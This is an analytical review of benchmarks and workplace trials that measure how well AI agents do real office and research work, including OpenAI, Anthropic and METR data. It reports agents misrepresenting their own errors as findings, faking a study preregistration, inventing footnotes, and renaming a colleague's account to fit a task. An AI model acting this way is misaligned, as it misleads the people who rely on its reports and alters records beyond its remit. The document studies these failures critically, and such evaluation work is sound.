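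The type of work explains the low scores on the index better than project length does. Brand and Burnham attributed the scores partly to length, since the index's projects average 29 hours, compared with seven for GDPval tasks. Win rates on GDPval did fall as tasks got longer. But five months after their review, the Center found no such fall within the index itself.

Both tests supply the context, but GDPval's instructions sometimes give more guidance. Many tell the agent where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. OpenAI removed this guidance in one experiment, which cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A one-sentence request like the finance manager's is closer to these prompts than to the originals.

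### What a perfect score would leave undone

In both tests, the agent reads a fixed brief, works without talking to anyone and submits once. Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores would therefore not show that AI can automate whole professions, which also involve getting feedback and following a firm's policies and plans. They expect high scores to accompany a change like the recent one in programming, where agents do more of the work and people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Their review also covers APEX-Agents, a test with deliberately untidy files but equally complete instructions.

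Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* took a similar view of GDPval in 2025. Models did well where a prompt could hold all the necessary context, and seemed weaker in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client wants but hasn't said. The article adds that junior staff also learn from routine tasks, so a firm that gives all such tasks to agents may end up with too few people who can check the results.

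Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to draw conclusions about whole jobs. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arise. This is reasonable for all remote work, but the index covers much less. They excluded projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, and they concede that an agent scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the excluded work. But they also left out writing projects, which would have raised the agents' scores.

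So Brand and Burnham are right about professions, but their argument is weaker for a freelancer who animates advertisements from a finished brief. Her client has already done the planning, and the project in the test covers nearly all of her job except finding the next client. If Fable 5 had passed on 90% of such projects, her clients would have had good reason to try it first. An employed clerk is better protected from this kind of automation as long as someone would have to write down everything she knows about the March invoices before an agent could start.

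## Tests where the agent must find its own context, and trials against an employer's standard

A finance manager who wrote every request in as much detail as a GDPval prompt would have little time for other work. She leaves out details that the clerk already knows, that are in a file somewhere, or that she has never had to put into words. Adding them is worthwhile only if it takes less time than doing the task.

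In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for the organisation's newsletter. He gave it, over two rounds, about forty comments, each a sentence or two long. The result still had so many small errors that he thought it better to start again himself.

How an agent gets missing context depends on where that context is. It can search for a fact in a folder. If only a colleague knows the fact, the agent has to realise this and ask. An unwritten standard, such as what a firm considers a clear chart, is harder still, because the agent has to infer it from earlier work. The simulated workplaces below mostly test searching, while unwritten standards matter more in trials at a real employer.

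### Simulated workplaces

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built an early test of this kind, TheAgentCompany, in December 2024. It imitates a small software firm, with a code repository, shared files, a project tracker and a chat system in which language models play the colleagues. The 175 tasks include programming, administration, finance and recruitment, and some require the agent to get information from a colleague. The agent earns points for passing checkpoints in each task. If it passes them all, it scores 1. Otherwise, its score is half the share of points it earned, so an agent that earns 80% of the points scores 0.4.

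The best agent in the first round, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30% and averaged 39% with partial credit included. Under the scoring rule, it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

Some of the failures were social. One agent asked a colleague whom it should meet next, was given a name, and stopped without contacting that person. Another could not find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. These models and their scores are long out of date, but the renaming is still a useful example of what an employer has to rule out, because the agent changed the firm's records to fit its instructions.

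Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data for AI, released APEX-Agents in January 2026. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The instructions are complete, but the agent has to find the relevant documents among a project's many files. It passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash led at first with 24%, and Google reported 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro a month later.

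About 500 investment bankers helped create BankerToolBench, another test from the first half of 2026. The agent receives the kind of request that a senior banker sends to a junior one. It has to look through a deal's confidential documents, find company filings and market data, and return several files, such as a financial model in a spreadsheet and a set of slides. The best model, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria, and the bankers considered none of its work ready to send to a client. One recurring problem was inconsistency between the files. The bankers' standard was high, however, since a junior banker's first draft seldom goes straight to a client either.

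On AA-Briefcase, a test of business work by the company Artificial Analysis, agents fully met the requirements of only 3% of tasks in June 2026. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives ratings instead for September's models, with 1,662 for Fable 5.1 and 1,562 for GPT-6 Astra. If these work like chess ratings, Fable 5.1 would win about 64% of direct comparisons. The ratings don't show whether the 3% has risen, because a model can rise in a ranking without producing usable work.

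The same company's AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can choose the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One question requires it to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If all the questions were equally difficult, Astra would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

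Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, consists of projects that experts had already completed in their own work. More than 300 experts contributed, and the tasks cover 55 non-physical occupations. *AI #172* quotes the computer scientist Dawn Song's announcement, which describes the grading as objective, with "No human judges". In the first results, GPT-5.5 passed 24% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 passed 22%, and many models passed none of the hardest ones, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

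Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, so success with one kind of commissioned work is not a reliable guide to success with another. Fable 5 also cost more, at about $15.70 per task against $3.80 for GPT-5.5, according to Song. Dividing by the pass rates gives about $71 and $16 for each task passed. A firm would pay more than that, because someone would have to check the work to find the roughly one in four tasks done acceptably.

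In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. These scores include partial credit, so they are a poor measure of how many tasks either model finished. The leaderboard also excluded nine of Fable's 122 results, in which a fallback model had done some of the work, so the two models were scored on slightly different tasks. The exclusion probably does not explain the whole lead, because even perfect scores on those nine tasks would close the gap only if Fable averaged about 25% or less on the others.

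### GDPx, a test built to be difficult

On 2 November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis and fourteen data partners. They call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models, partly because its tasks date from before agents were in common use. GDPx covers eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks.

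The 12% score partly reflects how the test makers chose the tasks. Kan and colleagues explain that it takes expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that today's models solve less than 20% of the time. Models will score low on a test built that way however much ordinary work they can do, so the test is mainly useful for tracking improvement.

Safety classifiers, which block requests about dangerous subjects, also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). The models might have been able to do some of the blocked tasks, but an employer in biology would still have to get the work done some other way.

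The 12% is already out of date. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken a substantial lead over Fable 5.2 by late November. The biggest jump was in alignment, from a previous best of 9.3% to 37.6%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A clerk uses similar judgement when she asks before paying $20,000 to a new supplier.

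Mowshowitz himself has a much lower opinion of the model. He writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it tends to do more than it was asked to. Asking for permission in a test is good behaviour, but it is only part of staying within the limits of a task.

### Partial credit and full success

| Test | What the agent has to find | Partial credit | Full success |
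| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TheAgentCompany | Information in files, company software and colleagues' replies | 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 24% at first, later 30% |
| APEX-Agents | Relevant documents in untidy project files | Not counted in the main score | 24% at first, later 33.5% |
| BankerToolBench | Data in deal documents, filings and market databases | Just over half of the criteria (GPT-5.4) | No output ready to send |
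| AA-Briefcase | Material for business tasks | Ratings only, highest 1,662 (September 2026) | 3% (June 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | What a past project required | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 | 24% (GPT-5.5, first results) |
| GDPx | Varies across eleven specialist fields | No separate figure | 12% overall score at launch |

These percentages cannot be compared across tests, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. The gap between the last two columns matters more, and a legal task shows how large it can be. In Harvey LAB-AA, the model receives a detailed brief and must find the relevant facts in several documents and write, for example, a memo. A memo that met 24 of 25 requirements but cited a nonexistent court case would have a rubric score of 96%. It would score zero on the test's main measure, because any material factual error results in a zero.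 A law firm would also consider the memo a failure, because a court can penalise a lawyer who files an invented case.

The rate of full success can also stay near zero for a long time while partial credit rises. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the agent meets all ten in about 1% of attempts (0.65¹⁰). At 90% it does so in 35% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. Real requirements are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands the request will miss several at once, so the rise is probably less sudden. Even so, a full success rate of 3% cited by a sceptic could rise quickly, and an agent advertised with a rubric score of 65% may produce almost no work that a client would accept.

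### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

No employer needs the work done in these tests. Ho wanted to know whether agents could do his own job, and he argued that benchmarks predict this poorly because they have to be quick to run and score, which limits them to tidy tasks with definite answers. He proposed giving agents work that people actually do and letting those people decide whether they would use the result.

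In February 2026, Ho picked three tasks because he expected them to be difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would put in during normal use.

The first was to rebuild the web page for an economic model with over forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code had access to the original page and the research paper behind it. It soon produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and a feature for comparing settings was missing. A visitor who didn't know the original could easily have believed the figures.

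The second was the newsletter article. Ho supplied the topic and the survey data, and Claude Opus 4.5 could read earlier articles to learn the house style. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some survey questions and explained a result with claims that Ho could find no justification for. His forty comments led to some fixes, but new problems appeared.

The third task needed the least thought and went worst. Ho wanted to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, transferred the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho would have stepped in, but he was watching only because he was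 running an experiment.

He then made forecasts that are unusually easy to score. For each task he gave the probability that AI would succeed by the end of 2026 and the date when he thought the chances would be even:

| Task | Success by the end of 2026 | Even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
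| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Together these imply a 10% to 25% chance that AI would manage at least one task by the end of the year, depending on how closely the outcomes are linked. The date for publishing follows roughly from a trend. Ho cites a finding that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, but double about twice a year. A five-hour horizon would become 3 to 7.5 minutes. Reaching two hours from there takes four to just over five doublings, which puts the date between early and late 2028. Ho acknowledged that the dates for the article had no such trend behind them.

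Ho did not expect to lose his job once AI could do the third task. If AI gets better than his colleagues at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, the difficult part becomes understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People often can't name such obstacles until they reach them. He therefore thinks that forecasts of when AI will do a job will usually be too early if they reduce the job to one activity.

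#### Eleven tasks in October

Epoch expanded the experiment into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had roughly the context of a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no help from people. The test therefore covered searching for context and inferring a standard from examples, but not asking a colleague.

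Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average rubric score of 65%. The rubrics contained the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. No task reached 100%, and Hong and colleagues write that the work on every one "would be rejected or revised if a human had submitted it".

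They also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier criteria. The models suggested promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, and it set a limit on how many tokens each could use. The limit was too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them. If a model would have been right 80% of the time with enough tokens, and the cut-off runs were typical, its score would have fallen to about 62% (0.8 × 0.78).

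A human researcher could also set the limit too low, but many would become suspicious when a fifth of the runs came back empty, and would look at a few before writing anything. The agent had the evidence it needed to find its error, but used it to support a conclusion instead. This kind of failure is harmful to an employer because the report looks finished, and someone who reads only the report has no reason to doubt it.

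The failure of Fable 5.1's graphic was more obvious, and a manager would notice it at a glance. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered graph with too much information. One of Epoch's designers, given the same task, made a clean and simple chart.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing it makes the agents look slightly worse. If the task had stayed as a twelfth and the agents had scored perfectly on it, an average of 65% would have risen to about 68%, and the number of tasks that meet the standard would have gone from none to one. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the average on the rest could stay low for years while agents do more of the work, so the list of dropped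 tasks may turn out to be a better record of progress than the score.

#### How much weight the result can bear

With only eleven tasks, an agent that truly met the standard on one task in five would still fail all of them about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). The October result makes it very unlikely that the leading models could do most of Epoch's work alone, but it is consistent with a success rate of zero, 10% or 15%.

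All the tasks also come from one employer, a research organisation that studies AI. Its staff probably know better than most how to set up an agent, which would help the models. But Epoch publishes its work and has exacting standards for accuracy and design, so a firm that needs an internal memo might accept work that Epoch would reject.

Allowing the agent only one attempt, without help, is a strict test. Many new employees would also have their first piece of work sent back, and Ho says he gets lots of helpful comments when he writes. Work marked "rejected or revised" ranges from a hopeless draft to one that needs ten minutes of editing, and only the hopeless draft would make the agent useless as a junior employee. The planning of the pilot experiment would still fail under a more generous rule, unless the supervisor checked the runs.

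#### The November models

Less than a month later, on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, Epoch AI published Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real Epoch tasks, and none met what Epoch now calls its employee standard.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. So even the models with the best general scores still did not do work that the index's makers would accept from a colleague. A few weeks is too short a time to expect much change on so strict a measure, so this result does not show that progress has stopped.

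Games show how fast some of the abilities that Ho found lacking can improve. To win at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, a model has to click on the right parts of the screen for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Unlike a game, publishing an article has no fixed rules or clear winner, but agents now seem much less likely to fail at such a task because they struggle to copy and paste.

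A second employer disliked one of the November models. Every, a company with about 30 staff, tries new models before their release on its own coding, writing, design and other office work. Mowshowitz quotes its verdict that "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2". The staff found it worse at writing than its predecessor, and it stopped too soon when it had to build a whole piece of software. Every's verdict is an opinion without a published score, and it reflects which model people like to use as well as whether the work is good enough. Some other users Mowshowitz quotes were delighted, mostly people with hard problems in mathematics and science. One said that Astra had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5.

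### Ethan Mollick and "jagged AGI"

Mollick is much more enthusiastic than Epoch about the same generation of models. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing, autumn 2025), he wrote that agents could do economically valuable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reproduced the findings of an economics paper from its data with almost no instructions. But he did not expect AI to replace whole jobs soon.

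In November 2026 he had early access to Fable 5.2 and gave it harder work. From a single prompt, the model turned a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he knew, no public instructions existed, so the model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to use the keys and the knob. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try.

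The result was less clear-cut when Mollick asked Fable for a business. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. He suspected he could make a real attempt at the business if someone worked on it a few hours a week, far more than the twenty minutes a month he had offered. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

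Mollick's other trials went wrong in ways that resemble Epoch's. He asked for an engaging online version of a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but so dull that he called it "a brutal slog", and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable's confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording also took no account of what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick had pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. An employer who gives an incomplete brief has the same difficulty, although an experienced course designer would probably have guessed that he did not want a dull fifteen-week course.

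For the last of these trials, Fable had to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, register its hypothesis and methods in advance, and write a paper. It estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by a similar amount in the UK when the fee rose from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not show comparable changes, so many of the extra companies may have done little business. Mollick considers the paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, and it took less than an hour of his time.

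The paper is not publishable, though. It is 182 pages long because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. As with the cluttered graph at Epoch, somebody needed to decide what to leave out. Fable also never registered the study, although Mollick had asked it to. It kept its plans in the project's own files and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Registration is meant to prevent this, because a researcher who has seen the results can choose a hypothesis that fits them. A reader would need the project's history as well as the paper to discover when Fable wrote the plans.

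In One Useful Thing, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it matches or exceeds human experts in some respects and falls well behind them in others. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This definition excludes work that involves dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Epoch could agree with Mollick and still reject the work, because average performance across many tasks can be high even if each deliverable has one fault that makes it unusable.

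Mollick and Epoch also used the models differently. Mollick chose the problems himself, gave feedback and could credit a result he had not expected, while Epoch allowed one attempt at work that Epoch already knew how to do. Mollick's method is better for discovering what a model can do with an expert's help, and Epoch's is better for deciding whether a model can do the work without one. No one, including Mollick, has fully checked the paper on filing fees.

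## AI laboratories as a test case: how much of their own work agents do

If agents can do the work of employees anywhere, it should be at the companies that develop them. Much of the work there is software, which agents do best, and the staff know the models' weaknesses better than any customer. The laboratories also have unreleased models stronger than any on sale, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out. He thinks they run these models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users get.

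Few other employers could afford to use agents as heavily as OpenAI does. At the prices it charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. Work that agents can't do under these conditions is probably also beyond them at a firm with an ordinary budget, but what they can do at a laboratory may not transfer to such a firm.

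### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) tracks how often agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. A second report with the same title, published in November, extends the series to October.

According to the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could establish, and its chart of success over time omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam says the November report uses an updated version of this method.

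The task lengths are an AI's estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. The judge is also an AI, and that is a reason for caution. On the Remote Labor Index, the automated judge accepted more than twice as much work as human judges did. Counting only tasks with a known outcome should reduce that problem, but it may also exclude the work whose quality is hardest to assess.

From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in each group.

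Success also depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents do badly at inference and serving code, which runs finished models for their users. This code has to be fast and dependable on a very large system, and a short test will not always show whether it is. The 79% for monitoring training runs doesn't show how many real problems the agents caught, because if most runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports that all is well will usually be right. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for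 building research infrastructure.

These differences make the overall rise harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. If they moved a tenth of their requests from inference code to monitoring, the average would rise by 5.4 points (0.1 × 54) without any improvement in the agents. The September report found especially notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But a change in tasks could explain the whole 23-point rise only if about 43% of requests had moved from the kind of work with the lowest success rate to the kind with the highest. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The agents therefore probably improved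 a good deal.

OpenAI also has some evidence that agents have taken over work from colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the questions. These researchers could still have asked a colleague, but more of them chose the agent. Their choice is closer to an employer's judgement than a classifier's score is, though researchers can often check advice about a broken experiment by running it again.

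People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their central ideas. Some staff complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone uses it at scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

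### What it means that Claude "leads" a task

Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, but in August it "led" only 26% of the company's AI research and development. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By this definition, an agent that reconciled the March invoices would count as leading the task even if the finance manager had to point out that a maintenance bill was charged at the wrong service tier.

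Naam reports in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work at Anthropic but completed none of it autonomously. OpenAI's figure for autonomous successes is 46%, but the two companies probably define autonomy differently. OpenAI counts a task as an autonomous success if nobody had to help after the researcher made the request. Anthropic would probably put many such tasks under "leads", because a person was still supervising. Anthropic's zero is therefore not evidence that its agents are worse than OpenAI's.

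Neither company's measure quite matches the employee standard. Under Anthropic's definition, supervision could mean either an occasional look at the results or hourly corrections. The 26% would be impressive if it meant occasional checks, since a manager also supervises a junior employee who leads a project, but much less so if it meant hourly corrections.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic also let METR, an outside research group, study its internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interview about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the laboratories give it access to models.

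METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the increase was due to AI. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

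METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Anthropic's progress had sped up by 0.9 times its old rate, so AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9, and without AI progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and much less from agents working on their own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

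Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR also had to rely on what Anthropic showed it. METR described its flow of information as "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests.

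The 1.9 figure is also uncertain, partly because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz thinks that if only public models are counted, a sceptic could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in speed. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, so it may rise fastest in the areas where Anthropic's models are improving most.

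Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises another explanation, from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They agree that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Naam reads their analysis as evidence that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this argument, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

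OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for the best models from any company on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, although its researchers use agents very heavily. The comparison is rough because the two indexes contain different benchmarks. Epoch's period also includes most of OpenAI's, so an acceleration at OpenAI could be larger than 17%. The comparison is a reason to doubt that heavy use of agents doubles the speed of progress at every laboratory, but it is weak evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic.

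### How agents that need help can still save most of the time

In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

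But even if the staff were right about themselves, Anthropic as a whole might progress only about twice as fast. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the speed of the whole increases by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half of the work is done 12 times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. The other half could include choosing what to study and waiting for experiments to finish or for a turn on the company's chips. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' time.

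The same distinction explains why agents can save a lot of time without being very autonomous. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task that it completes alone 46% of the time. She spends 20 minutes checking the result and, if it is wrong, another 30 minutes helping the agent fix it. On average she spends 36 minutes on the task (20 + 0.54 × 30), so she works five times as fast as she would alone. If she had to redo every failed task herself from the start, the average would be 117 minutes and she would work only about 1.5 times as fast. The agent succeeds equally often in both cases, but its failures take her longer to fix in the second. OpenAI's researchers can probably fix such failures faster than a manager who can't read the agent's code.

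OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with the agents do as much work as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the factor of 12 in the polls, though the question was hypothetical.

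In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024. This is the most direct comparison of an agent with an employee in the laboratories' records. But the researchers were choosing an assistant that they would direct and check, and they did not say that the model could do the engineer's job if they left for a month.

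### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the laboratories' records show that benchmarks are badly misleading about what agents can do. In September he pointed out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than over the first seven months as a whole.

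Naam compared this with predictions based on benchmarks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a METR time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have had an 80% horizon of about four hours and GPT-6 Astra about 11 hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 about how AI might soon improve itself, also forecast about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam admits that the figures are not directly comparable, but he considered a 16- to 44-fold gap too large to ignore.

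His 80% horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI come from a November update, after Google had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He reached the OpenAI figure by raising the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Google published data for only one period, so its figure cannot show a trend, but finding a similar result at a second company makes it less likely that the short horizon is a quirk of OpenAI's records.

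Part of the gap in Naam's comparison arises because its long horizons are predictions. A factor of 33 over 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon that METR has measured is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that measurement reduces the gap to a factor of about 15.

The people being compared also differ, because METR times newcomers to each task. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for someone who knows the project and needs only a tenth as long, most of the remaining gap could disappear. Naam replies that a factor of ten is too small to explain a 33-fold gap. That is true for the predicted horizon, but a factor of ten nearly explains the gap with the measured one. However, Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, and OpenAI's researchers had stronger models by October, so the fair comparison probably lies between the measured and predicted horizons.

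OpenAI's tasks and scoring are also harder on agents than METR's. METR's tasks have complete instructions, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may change her mind halfway through. She may also step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded without her, and the task is then not recorded as an autonomous success. However, researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, which favours the agents.

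The success rate that Naam chose matters even more for his claim that real progress is slow. A curve of the kind METR uses can be fitted to OpenAI's rates for the two groups of tasks, with three and six hours as their typical lengths. It gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

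The 50% success horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, which is between METR's seven-month trend and the four months that Anthropic uses. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Each month's curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to fit it, but they are close to Naam's own estimates. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

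Naam is right that a benchmark horizon does not show how long a manager can leave an agent alone with real work. He is also right that progress is slow at an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer needs. He overstates the case if he means that progress on real tasks is slow in general, because agents' autonomous success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

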